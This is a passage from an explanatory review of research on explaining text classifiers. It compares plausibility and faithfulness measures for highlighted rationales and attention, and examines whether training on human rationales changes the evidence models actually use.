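Mohseni and Ragan defend human evaluation on the grounds that people need to understand a machine's reasons before they can trust it and use it for real decisions. They argue that researchers must therefore evaluate whether people find its explanations relevant and understandable. Nguyen's experiment supports their argument, because some highlights did well in the deletion test but still misled readers. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (2022) adds that automatic scores depend heavily on the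 model, which makes it hard to compare explanations from different classifiers. It recommends that researchers with a particular application in mind test explanations on that task.

One argument against relying on human ratings is that people can't judge an explanation's faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. The ratings Hase and Bansal collected suggest that people are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. And people often disagree, so a result may depend on whom the researchers asked.

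These objections are strong against choices and ratings, but much weaker against tasks with an answer that researchers can check. When someone predicts how a model will classify an edited review, researchers compare the prediction with the model's output, so the person's taste in explanations doesn't matter. Such tasks take more work. Hase and Bansal's students had to learn how each explanation method worked, while Strout and colleagues' workers only had to read a review and pick a set of highlights.

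The right task also depends on the explanation's purpose. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested explanations for three purposes: revealing how a model behaves, justifying its predictions and helping people investigate uncertain predictions. They found that the methods had different strengths. RA-CNN's sentences did best in a test of justification, which is little reason to expect them to do better for the other two purposes.

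## Does a preferred explanation describe how the model decided?

Strout and colleagues never reran the network with a highlighted sentence removed, so they did not measure faithfulness. RA-CNN's sentences may reflect its decisions better or worse than AT-CNN's reflect its own. The sentence weights don't show which, because a sentence can have a large weight without affecting the label. Later studies that measured faithfulness in other models give little reason to assume that a convincing explanation is also faithful.

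### Measuring faithfulness by removing text

DeYoung and colleagues measure faithfulness by the model's confidence in the label it predicted from the full text. Write *m(x)* for its confidence when it reads the full text *x*, and *r* for the rationale. Then

*comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)*

*sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)*

Suppose a classifier is 90 percent confident that a review is positive. If its confidence falls to 55 percent without the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If its confidence falls to 85 percent with only the rationale, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier was more confident without its supposed evidence.

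DeYoung and colleagues didn't report these measures for select-then-predict models, whose classifiers read only the rationale. For models that score every word, they removed the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and averaged the results. They used this procedure to compare three ways of scoring words for the same trained classifier: attention, gradients, and LIME, which repeatedly hides random words and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

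The table shows their results for the film reviews and for e-SNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first column shows how well the word ranking matches human marks, with 1 as a perfect match.

| | Match with human marks | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films: attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
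| Films: gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Films: LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Films: random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI: attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI: gradients | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI: LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI: random scores | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, attention matched the human marks best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, meaning that removing its top words reduced the classifier's confidence the least. LIME matched the marks only slightly better than random scores did, yet removing its top words reduced confidence the most. On e-SNLI, however, LIME came first on all three measures, so plausibility and faithfulness don't always conflict.

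Both measures have weaknesses. Film reviews tend to repeat the same opinion, so a classifier may rely on eight sentences of praise, and its confidence may barely fall when three of them are removed. Low comprehensiveness would then show that the explanation is incomplete, not wrong. Removing words also produces text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which alone may lower its confidence.

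### Weight and influence

RA-CNN and AT-CNN are simple enough that the influence of each sentence on the score can be calculated exactly. Write *w* for the list *w_pos* minus the list *w_neg*. The score that decides between the two labels is *w · d*, and *d* is the weighted sum of the sentence vectors, so

*w · d = a_1 (w · x_1) + a_2 (w · x_2) + … + a_n (w · x_n)*

Each term is one sentence's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its own score. The weight is never negative, but the score can be positive, negative or zero. An explanation that ranks sentences by weight leaves out the score.

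In the invented three-sentence review, each sentence's score is the first number of its vector minus the second. The plot sentence scores 0, the praise 0.8 and the complaint −0.8.

| Sentence | Own score | RA-CNN weight | RA-CNN contribution | AT-CNN weight | AT-CNN contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Praise | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Complaint | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.48 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
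| Total | | | 0.24 | | 0.16 |

AT-CNN's top sentence, the plot, contributes nothing. If it is removed, the other two weights have to add up to one again, so they rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The score becomes 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the network's confidence in "positive" rises from 0.540 to 0.599. Comprehensiveness is therefore about −0.06. The plot sentence did affect the result, but only by taking up weight that the other sentences would have had. (If the other weights stayed as they were, the confidence would not change at all, so the result depends on how the sentence is removed.)

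RA-CNN's top sentence, the praise, does much better. Removing it lowers the score to −0.48 and the confidence from 0.560 to 0.382, a comprehensiveness of about 0.18, and changes the label to "negative". But RA-CNN's second-ranked sentence, the complaint, counts against the predicted label, and removing it raises the confidence to 0.673.

Ranking the sentences by contribution would correct both explanations. Each network would then show the praise first and the complaint last.

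The example shows only what can happen. Other invented numbers could make AT-CNN's top sentence decisive and RA-CNN's irrelevant. To find out which network's explanations are more faithful, someone would have to run the trained networks on real reviews and either calculate the contributions or remove the top sentences.

### The dispute over attention

The calculation is less informative for networks whose vectors mix information from several words or sentences, so researchers have tested attention in these networks by experiment. In 2019 they disagreed about whether attention explains anything.

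Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, shuffled the attention weights at random and checked whether the output changed. (Wallace also helped design RA-CNN and AT-CNN.) If the weights explain a decision, moving a large weight from "wonderful" to "the" should change the output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased the vectors with the highest weights first and counted how many they had to erase before the decision changed. They often had to erase a large share, so vectors with low weights must have mattered too. Both pairs of researchers concluded that a high weight need not mean a large influence.

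Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) describes them as arguing that attention might still offer a plausible account of a decision, even if not a faithful one. On that reading, the two sides disagreed partly about what counts as an explanation, and the reply does not rebut the evidence against faithfulness.

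Mohankumar and colleagues looked for the cause of the problem in LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and produce a vector called a *hidden state* at each step. Each hidden state carries information from earlier words, so the hidden states of a text tend to be similar. If they were identical, any weights that add up to one would produce the same document vector, so the weights would explain nothing about the model's decision.

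To measure the resemblance, they used *conicity*. It compares the direction of each hidden state *h_t* with that of the average hidden state *h̄*, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match:

*conicity = average of cos(h_t , h̄) over all words t*

Ordinary LSTMs had a conicity between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. Their attention was often not even plausible. In Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0 percent of the text but received 28.6 percent of the attention.

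The remedy was to penalise conicity during training:

*L = L_label + λ × conicity*

This resembles the hybrid that Zhang and colleagues suggested, but the penalty requires no human marks. On the Yelp reviews, it reduced conicity from 0.53 to 0.06, while accuracy fell only from 95.6 to 95.4 percent. On questions about news articles, accuracy fell more, from 63.1 to 58.2 percent. Shuffling the weights now changed the output much more, and in several datasets the decision changed after far fewer erasures. The weights also agreed better with gradients. The correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI, the dataset from which e-SNLI was made.

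Mohankumar and colleagues then asked 15 computer science graduates to compare the two networks' attention on 200 examples from each of four datasets. Three people saw each example, with the predictions and both sets of highlighted words, and chose the set that better explained the prediction. They preferred the changed network's words in 72.3 percent of the Yelp reviews and in 62.2 to 99.0 percent of examples from the other datasets. They could skip unclear cases, but the paper doesn't report how many they skipped.

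So people can clearly prefer a network's explanations even when it hasn't learned from human rationales. In this study, one change to the network improved both plausibility and faithfulness. But the graduates couldn't observe the improvement in faithfulness, and the evidence for it comes from the shuffling and erasing tests. They probably just liked seeing less punctuation highlighted, since its share of the attention on Yelp fell to 3.1 percent.

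It is unclear how much of this applies to AT-CNN. Its sentence vectors don't carry information from other sentences, which removes one reason for them to be alike. But its filters never produce negative numbers, so two sentence vectors cannot point in opposite directions. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Strout and colleagues report how similar the vectors were.

### How faithful are human rationales?

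RA-CNN learns to imitate human marks, so it helps to know how those marks score on the two measures. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, using six datasets and four kinds of classifier. The classifiers ranged from logistic regression, which adds up a score for each word, to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four classifiers, removing the human rationales lowered confidence by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. Showing it only the rationales lowered its confidence by 0.15 on MultiRC and 0.23 on e-SNLI. (The paper reports sufficiency as one minus this drop, so higher is better.) In five of the six datasets, RoBERTa kept less of its confidence when shown only the rationales than the simpler logistic regression or random forest classifiers did. The rationales were the same for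 every classifier, so whether a highlighted passage is faithful depends on the model it is meant to explain.

Sometimes the annotator caused the problem by leaving out relevant text. One item asks whether a text supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the human rationale omits the album's title. The model's confidence fell almost to zero when it was given only the rationale. In another item, an annotator marked only one of two insults in a comment, and removing that insult made almost no difference because the other was still there.

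In other cases the marks were good, but the model hadn't learned to use them. In one e-SNLI item, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" down in the second. A person can see the contradiction from those two words alone, but the model's confidence fell sharply when they were its only input.

The measures can also mislead. One dataset contains comments from Wikipedia, and annotators highlighted personal attacks. A harmless comment has nothing to highlight, so its rationale is empty. The model assumed that there was no attack even when it received no text at all. For one friendly comment its confidence fell by only 0.03 without any text, which makes the empty rationale look almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by dividing each fall by the fall that results from removing the whole text:

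*normalised comprehensiveness = [m(x) − m(x without r)] / [m(x) − m(empty text)]*

*normalised sufficiency = 1 − [m(x) − m(r)] / [m(x) − m(empty text)]*

Higher is better for both measures, and an empty rationale now scores zero on each. The correction removed some differences between labels, but on the film reviews, human rationales were still more comprehensive for negative reviews than for positive ones.

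Lower confidence also doesn't always mean more errors. On MultiRC, RoBERTa was less confident but more accurate when it read only the human rationales. The scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had settled, so two equally accurate copies of a model may differ in how well the same rationale describes them.

### Does plausibility predict faithfulness?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, studied language models and found no tendency for explanations that resemble human marks to be more faithful.

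Removing almost any words lowers a model's confidence, so they compare each explanation with random selections of words. They keep the 20 percent of words that the explanation ranks highest, remove the rest and measure how much of the model's confidence remains. They then do the same with 50 random selections of equal size. The explanation's *win rate* is the share of these selections that it beats, so 50 percent is no better than chance. In tests with deletion on four English datasets, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method scored below 50 percent.

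For e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty compared how often each explanation won with how much it overlapped the words people had marked, using both attention and gradients on three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. All six correlations were practically zero, ranging from −0.018 to 0.033. Each was based on about 350 to 490 examples, enough to detect a correlation of 0.14 fairly reliably, so a weaker link remains possible. The measurements are also noisy, because a fifth of an e-SNLI text is only three or four words, and noise pushes correlations towards zero.

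An explanation that looks strange to people isn't necessarily more faithful to the model, either. For a film review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", one model's gradients ranked the word "a" highest. This explanation beat none of the random selections, so it was unfaithful as well as implausible.

The win rate depends heavily on how the unwanted words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty either deleted them or replaced them with words from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away a label. On e-SNLI, attention-based explanations from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. The same highlighted words from the same model therefore count as faithful under deletion but worse than chance under replacement. On long film reviews, the model's win rate was higher with replacement (91.8 percent)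 than with deletion (71.3 percent).

Neither figure is clearly the right one, because deletion leaves a broken text and replacement may introduce words that point to another label. Llama's result on e-SNLI was the most extreme. In 23 of 28 comparisons of attention, both methods led to the same conclusion about whether the win rate was above 55 percent, the minimum Basu and Chakraborty require as positive evidence. They recommend reporting both figures and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

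Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, avoid removing text and look inside the model instead. They studied explanations that six versions of the language model Gemma 2 wrote in their own words. Their method is called *activation patching*:

1. Run the model on a question and save its internal vectors for every word and layer.
2. Change a few words of the question so that the correct answer changes, and run the model again.
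3. Repeat the second run, but insert one of the saved vectors, and measure how far the probability of the original output recovers.

Doing this for each word and layer gives a table of how much each vector matters. Yeo and colleagues made one table for the answer and another for the written explanation, and scored faithfulness by how similar the two tables were. A high score means the same parts of the computation produced both the answer and the explanation. That is reasonable evidence of faithfulness, though an explanation could presumably draw on the right vectors and still describe them wrongly.

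GPT-4o, another language model, rated the plausibility of the explanations on six criteria, with human-written explanations for reference. Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated on both tasks, e-SNLI and a test of common sense. But the comparison covered only six models, and Yeo and colleagues urge caution. One criterion was whether the explanation accurately reflects the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o could not know from reading the explanation.

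The two findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Yeo and colleagues compared models, and the larger ones and those trained to follow instructions tended to write better explanations, answer more questions correctly and score higher on faithfulness. On e-SNLI, the smallest model without such training answered 59 percent of questions correctly and scored 0.08 on faithfulness, while a larger model with it answered 90 percent correctly and scored 0.41. General ability could produce the correlation between plausibility and faithfulness even if the two were otherwise unrelated. Basu and Chakraborty compared explanations of different texts by the same model, so differences in ability between models could not create a correlation.

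By analogy, better students may both write more clearly and report their reasoning more accurately, so clarity and accuracy would be correlated across a class. But one student's clearest essay wouldn't necessarily be the one that reports their reasoning most accurately.

The studies also used different kinds of explanation, highlighted words in one and written explanations in the other, and their tests of faithfulness have little in common. Such tests often give conflicting results even for the same explanations. On a set of common-sense questions, two of the Gemma models scored 0.89 and 0.15 on an older test but 0.39 and 0.37 on Yeo and colleagues' own test.

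Neither result applies directly to RA-CNN and AT-CNN. Choosing between them means choosing between models, as in the study of Gemma. But they were almost equally accurate, so general ability can't explain much of the difference between their explanations. RA-CNN's training on persuasive marks is a reason to expect its explanations to be more plausible, but not to expect them to be more faithful.

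### Other kinds of highlight

Highlights can mark pairs of words or phrases as well as single words or sentences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026; doctoral thesis, University of Copenhagen) compares highlighted words with pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Pairs are useful when a model has to relate two texts. If a claim places the Rodney King riots in "the most populous county in the USA" and the evidence mentions "Los Angeles County", highlighting the two phrases as a pair shows how the evidence supports the claim.

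The comparison covers two models and two tasks, SNLI and fact-checking. A pair of phrases contains more words than a single highlighted word, so the tests remove the same number of words for each kind of highlight. They also count how often the predicted label changes rather than how far confidence falls. Pairs of phrases agreed best with human annotations and were the most faithful as measured by sufficiency, but single words were more faithful as measured by comprehensiveness.

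Another study in the thesis tests highlights in cases where the model's answer reveals which information it used. For example, a model may have learned a fact involving Havana and then read a text that gives Accra instead. If it answers "Accra", it must have used the text, and a faithful explanation should highlight that word. Gradient-based methods, which are widely used, did this poorly. The position of the relevant information also affected all the methods.

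Sun also describes two ways of getting a model to explain in words why it is uncertain about a claim. Both first identify pairs of phrases that agree or conflict. One then mentions the pairs in the model's instructions, and the other adjusts the model's attention towards them. Both produced more faithful explanations than ordinary instructions did, and people generally preferred them. Adjusting the attention produced more faithful explanations than mentioning the pairs did, but people found the explanations from mentioning the pairs more helpful.

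## Does training on human rationales change what a model explains on new texts?

Training on human rationales usually brings the explanations a model displays on new texts closer to human marks, and people tend to prefer them. It is less clear whether the training also changes the evidence the model relies on. Suppose a classifier like the invented one for pneumonia relies on the hospital's name and displays it too, and its developers then train it on doctors' highlights. They hope it will both rely on symptoms and display them, but it might display symptoms while still relying on the name, or rely on symptoms while still displaying the name.

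Measures of plausibility can detect only a change in the explanation a model displays. To detect a change in the evidence the model uses, researchers have to alter the input and see whether the output changes, or test the model on inputs where the clues it used to rely on no longer work. Better accuracy on ordinary test data shows only that training has changed the model's decisions in some way.

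### A penalty on attention

RA-CNN learns from marked sentences in a separate first stage. The more usual method trains the whole network at once and adds a penalty when its attention differs from the human marks. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* uses a typical version for single words. If an annotator marked *k* words in a sentence, the target distribution *q* gives each of them a weight of 1/*k* and every other word a weight of zero. Training then minimises

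*L = L_label + λ × KL(q ‖ a)*

where *L_label* is the error on the labels and *a* is the network's attention. The *KL divergence* measures how far the attention is from the target:

*KL(q ‖ a) = average of log[(1/k) / a_i] over the marked words i*

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the marked words lose weight. In the invented sentence "Critics absolutely loved it", an annotator marked "absolutely loved".

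| | Critics | absolutely | loved | it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention without the penalty | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.26 |
| Attention with the penalty | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Attention mostly on "loved" | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

With *λ* at 0.3, the value in the study, the penalties in the last three rows are 0.38, 0.03 and 0.23. The last row shows a drawback of the method. "Loved" is enough to determine the label, yet a network that attends almost only to "loved" gets a penalty about seven times as large as one that also attends to "absolutely". The target treats all marked words as equally important, although the annotator never claimed they were.

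The penalty also applies only to the attention weights, not to the word vectors they multiply. The study uses an LSTM, whose vectors mix information from several words, so training could move the weights to the marked words while the decision still depends on other words.

### The same method on two datasets

The network in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* receives a sentence with a marked source and target and classifies the relation between them. In "I respect my collaborator", the source is "I", the target is "my collaborator" and the rationale is "respect". The MPQA dataset records whether the source feels positive, negative or neutral about the target, and the GFBF ("good for, bad for") dataset records whether the source helps or harms the target.

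The researchers trained the same network with and without the penalty. This comparison is close to the stricter test that Zhang and colleagues' proposed hybrid would have allowed, but the network's attention is on words instead of sentences.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers first found the word that most influenced each prediction. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and chose the one whose replacement lowered the network's confidence most. They then counted how many words someone would have to inspect, in order of attention, before reaching that word, and added up the attention on all the words ranked above it. If "loved" were the most influential word in the invented sentence, it would rank fourth in the attention without the penalty, with 0.9 of the attention on the words above it. For GFBF, the researchers measured plausibility in the same two ways, using the rationale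 word instead of the most influential one.

| GFBF | Rationale word: words inspected | Attention ranked above it | Most influential word: words inspected | Attention ranked above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 8.00 | 0.80 | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| 100 rationales | 1.73 | 0.13 | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| All rationales | 1.55 | 0.11 | 2.02 | 0.10 |

The figures for the most influential word come from correct predictions. For wrong predictions, the number of words inspected fell from 8.71 to 3.24 with 100 rationales and to 2.68 with all the rationales.

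If the words were ranked at random, about half the attention would rank above the relevant word. Without training on rationales, the share was around 0.8, so the network was systematically attending to the wrong words. In the sentence "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the network attended to the target, Medicare, when trained without rationales and to "hurt" when trained with them.

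On GFBF, the displayed attention changed and described the network better. Accuracy also rose from 80.4 to 88.7 percent, so the network's decisions changed too. However, the measures give only the distance between attention and influence, so the attention may have moved to words the network was already using, or the network may have begun to use the words that now receive more attention. The gain in accuracy makes it likely that the words the network uses changed at least partly, but it can't show how much of the improvement in faithfulness came from this.

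On MPQA the penalty had a different effect, raising accuracy from 62.4 to 68.7 percent and producing explanations that people preferred. The researchers took 200 examples that both networks had classified correctly, showed online workers the two attention displays for each, and collected about 700 judgements. Workers first said whether each display was a sensible explanation and, if both were, which one they preferred. They judged the trained attention better 34.7 percent of the time and the untrained attention better 18.0 percent, with 47.3 percent draws. That ratio of almost two to one is close to the one Strout and colleagues found for sentences. The workers considered the untrained attention sensible in 87.9 percent of the judgements, so a draw often meant that both displays were good.

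But the preferred display, the trained attention on MPQA, was not faithful. Someone inspecting the words in order of attention would need to read 16.98 words on average to reach the most influential one, and 0.688 of the attention ranked above it, which is worse than a random order. The study doesn't report these figures for the untrained attention on MPQA, so it is unclear whether training made the attention more or less faithful.

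The researchers suspect the human rationales were too long. Rationales average fewer than two words in GFBF and more than four in MPQA, and some of those words are redundant. In one sentence about China's "dissatisfaction over" the Taiwan issue, a network doesn't need "over" to predict the label, but the penalty pushes attention towards it as strongly as towards "dissatisfaction". The researchers recommend marking only the smallest set of words that determines the label.

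This is plausible, but they did not test it by shortening the rationales in MPQA and training again. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the number of labels. Some MPQA rationales have no single decisive word. For example, replacing any one word in "rubbed their palms at length", a rationale for a positive feeling, may change the prediction very little. The "most influential word" would then be partly a matter of chance, but chance alone should bring the share of attention ranked above it towards 0.5, not to 0.688.

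### Plausible attention from other sources

Human marks are not the only way to make attention more plausible. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared three penalties on the attention of LSTM classifiers. (This is not the Nguyen who had people guess a network's output in 2018.) One penalty used human marks. Another used a rough substitute for them, and the third only required the attention to be concentrated:

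*L_attention = −[a_1 log a_1 + a_2 log a_2 + … + a_n log a_n]*

With logarithms to the base *n*, the number of words, this is 1 when all words have equal weight and 0 when one word has all the weight.

The substitute gave weight only to nouns, verbs, adjectives and a few other words. These content words make up 73 percent of the words people marked in e-SNLI. For restaurant reviews and hate speech, the researchers also weighted each word by how often annotators had marked it in the dataset, so the substitute still relied indirectly on human marks. For e-SNLI, they weighted each word by its similarity to the words in the other sentence.

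Nguyen and colleagues report that training on the human marks by penalising the attention weights directly did not work in their networks. Attention weights must add up to one, whereas an annotator makes a separate yes-or-no choice about each word. They therefore turned each word's raw attention score into a separate number between 0 and 1 and trained these to overlap with the marks. The displayed weights still came from the usual softmax.

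Training on human marks made the attention more plausible on all three datasets, meaning that its ranking of words matched the marks more closely. The concentration penalty helped only marginally, and at a high setting it lowered the F1 score on e-SNLI from 0.815 to about 0.793. In one e-SNLI item, the model must decide whether "Two children are on a rug" follows from a longer sentence about two children lying on a rug with some wooden bricks. At the high setting, the attention concentrated on "with" in the longer sentence and "rug" in the shorter one. The substitute did even better than the human marks on the restaurant reviews, but it had little effect on hate speech, probably because the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another.

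Human marks also reduced classification performance on e-SNLI. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to annotators, who tended not to highlight words that occur in both sentences. When one sentence follows from another because they share most of their words, a network needs to use exactly those words.

The number of LSTM layers affected plausibility more than any of the penalties did. Networks with three or five layers classified better but had less plausible attention, whichever penalty they used. Each layer mixes in more information from the surrounding words, which makes it harder to distinguish individual words by their vectors. In early experiments with BERT-like models, the researchers saw little hope of getting plausible explanations from any single part of the attention. They measured only plausibility and classification, so their results show that the explanations changed, but not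 whether the models used different evidence to classify the texts.

Language models can also mark the evidence used for training. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) worked on medical coding, which assigns standard diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. They had Google's Gemini 2 Flash pick out the passages that support each code, and used these as training targets. To check the results, they had medical professionals mark the evidence in 150 summaries.

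One approach added an attention penalty to PLM-ICD, an existing coding model. The F1 score for the match between its highest-weighted words and the experts' marks rose from 9.5 to 10.6 out of 100, while coding performance hardly changed. A doctor would probably not notice the improvement. The form of the penalty may partly explain why the gain was so small. It rewards a weight of 1 on every marked word, but attention weights add up to 1, so the words in a marked passage can't each have a weight of 1 when there are several.

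The other approach trained a model to find each supporting passage in the text and label it with its medical code. This model scored 26.5 for finding exact passages, compared with 4.1 for PLM-ICD's attention and 18.2 for Gemini itself. Li and colleagues explain that Gemini sometimes missed passages, while the trained model learned from many summaries what the evidence for a code looks like and found it more consistently. Gemini was still better at matching single words, scoring 29.4 to the model's 21.8.

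In this design, the model assigns a code by labelling a passage with it, so the explanation is part of the decision. This gives readers more reason to trust the displayed explanation than an attention penalty does, although it doesn't explain why the model labelled the passage as it did. Plausibility improved, but the average F1 score over the 50 most common codes fell from 61.1 to 53.5. Li and colleagues tested faithfulness for coding models trained on codes alone, but their main results don't include this test for the models trained on rationales.

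### How many rationales are needed?

A small number of rationales can change the display a great deal. On GFBF, 100 rationales reduced the number of words to inspect almost as much as the full set did, and in both datasets they produced about half of the total gain in classification. Those 100 are about 4 percent of the rationales in MPQA and 13 percent of those in GFBF. When the researchers used only some of the rationales, they increased the penalty on each in proportion, so each rationale counted ten times as much when they used a tenth of the set.

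These few rationales work only if there is plenty of other training data. In a separate test, the researchers trained the network on just 200 examples, all with rationales. It did worse than a network trained on every example, with rationales for only 50 of them on GFBF or 100 on MPQA. The network seems to learn most of the task from the labels, and a few rationales then correct its attention.

Li and colleagues needed even fewer marks to improve the targets that Gemini wrote. For each of the five most common codes, they added marked examples from five summaries to Gemini's instructions. For high blood pressure, the match between the words Gemini chose and the experts' marks rose from 27.0 to 53.8. They then trained a model for each code on Gemini's passages. Using the better targets raised the trained model's match with the experts' marks from 55.8 to 64.9 for high blood pressure but lowered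 it from 53.2 to 49.7 for diabetes.

At the other extreme, Metzner and colleagues had 96,679 training rationales for 87,252 pathology reports. From each report, a model has to identify which of 69 possible sites the patient's cancer began in. They added each rationale to the training data as a separate short text with the same label as its report, instead of using a penalty. In early tests, this had worked better than two ways of building the rationales into the network, one of which used them to control attention. As a check, they trained other models with an equal number of additional full reports.

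| Percent | Reports only | With rationales added | With more reports added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model: accuracy | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.3 |
| Standard model: average F1 per site | 56.7 | 57.1 | 61.1 |
| Model with phrase attention: accuracy | 90.0 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Model with phrase attention: average F1 per site | 59.7 | 61.7 | 62.5 |

Adding reports helped more than adding rationales on every measure, and Metzner and colleagues advise anyone who mainly wants accuracy to label more reports. The comparison is a little unfair to rationales because the two sets have the same number of items, but a report averages 594 words and a rationale 14. The sets may also take different amounts of work to produce. Metzner and colleagues agree with Zaidan and colleagues that marking a rationale while assigning the label makes the best use of an annotator's time.

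Smaller sets of rationales did not help here. When the researchers added 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for ten common cancer sites, overall performance usually fell slightly, by less than two points. Results for single sites were erratic. For thyroid cancer, the standard model's F1 score was zero without rationales, 0.226 with 100 and only 0.089 with 1,000. A hundred marks improved the sentiment network because they identified the relevant parts of sentences it already had. The cancer rationales were added as separate short texts, which look quite unlike the full reports the model has to classify and don't identify the relevant parts of them.

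Training on rationales made the display more plausible. On 2,446 test reports with human marks, the model with phrase attention gave high weights to more of the marked words when it had been trained on rationales. But additional reports improved attention to single words about as much as rationales did, and only attention to phrases clearly benefited more from rationales than from additional reports. Neither kind of training data included instructions about attention. Part of the improvement researchers see after adding rationales may therefore come from having more data of any kind.

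### Do the decisions improve?

If training on rationales changes the evidence a model uses, its classifications should change too, especially on texts unlike its training texts. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested this with four small language models and 14 versions of six tasks, including film sentiment, hate speech and finding names in news text. The researchers penalised attention in the last layer of each model and trained every combination three times. They measured only classification, not the explanations the models would give.

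The penalty raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations, about as many as one would expect if it made no difference. The improvement was consistent across training runs in about ten combinations, five of which involved BERT. GPT-Neo did not improve consistently on any task. Each combination had only three runs, so some real effects may have gone unnoticed.

The largest reported gain was in a task where a model decides whether a sentence about a topic such as the minimum wage contains an argument. The rationales are the parts of the sentence that state the argument. Training on them raised BERT's F1 score by 14 percent on new topics, compared with 1 percent on topics it had seen in training. Classifiers for this task tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics, which does not help them with other topics. The most natural explanation is that BERT came to rely less on topic words,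 which would mean that the training changed the evidence it uses. But the other three models showed no such gain from the same training, so a developer cannot count on it.

Earlier studies of the same idea also disagree. According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Stacey and colleagues (2022) improved models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, on both familiar data and data from other sources. But Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found that guidance from rationales does not necessarily help on unfamiliar data.

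The study also casts some doubt on the advice to keep rationales short. Several people had marked each hate speech post, and the researchers compared keeping only the words that every annotator had marked with keeping every word that anyone had marked. The longer rationales mostly led to better classification, so words that seem redundant, or that only one person noticed, can evidently help a model learn the task. This is consistent with the findings on MPQA, where long rationales also improved accuracy and only faithfulness was poor. Accurate decisions and faithful attention may require different marks.

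### Changing the evidence itself

Researchers can best distinguish what an explanation shows from what the model uses by planting a misleading clue in the data and checking whether the model relies on it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with images. They placed pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and trained models to name the item. Each training set also contained a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image, which matched the correct answer in up to 95 percent of the images. In the main test the shortcut was random, so a model that relied on it would do badly.

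Dembinsky and colleagues used the outline of the clothing as the rationale in two ways. Some methods penalised the explanation, as an attention penalty does. These methods used gradients to measure how strongly each part of the image affected the prediction, and penalised the model when the important parts lay outside the clothing. Other methods changed the training images. One showed the model the clothing without its surroundings, and another removed the clothing and penalised the model if it was still confident.

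To find out which evidence a model used, they showed it images with everything hidden except the clothing, and others with everything hidden except the shortcut:

*preference for the clothing = accuracy with only the clothing − accuracy with only the shortcut*

A model that has learned to recognise clothes should have a high positive value, and one that depends on the shortcut a negative one.

The methods that penalised explanations improved the displayed explanations most, raising the share that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The methods that changed the images raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and also made the models rely more on the clothing. Explanations were not reliably more faithful when they were more plausible or when the model was more robust.

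The reported gains in accuracy are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each method using the same test accuracy they report. But this should affect both kinds of method, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

Showing only the clothing helped most when the shortcut was a square or a background, because hiding the surroundings removes it. It helped less when the shortcut was a tint, because a tint also covers the clothing. When the training images had no shortcut, none of the methods made a noticeable difference, since a model that already uses the right evidence gains little from guidance on which evidence to use.

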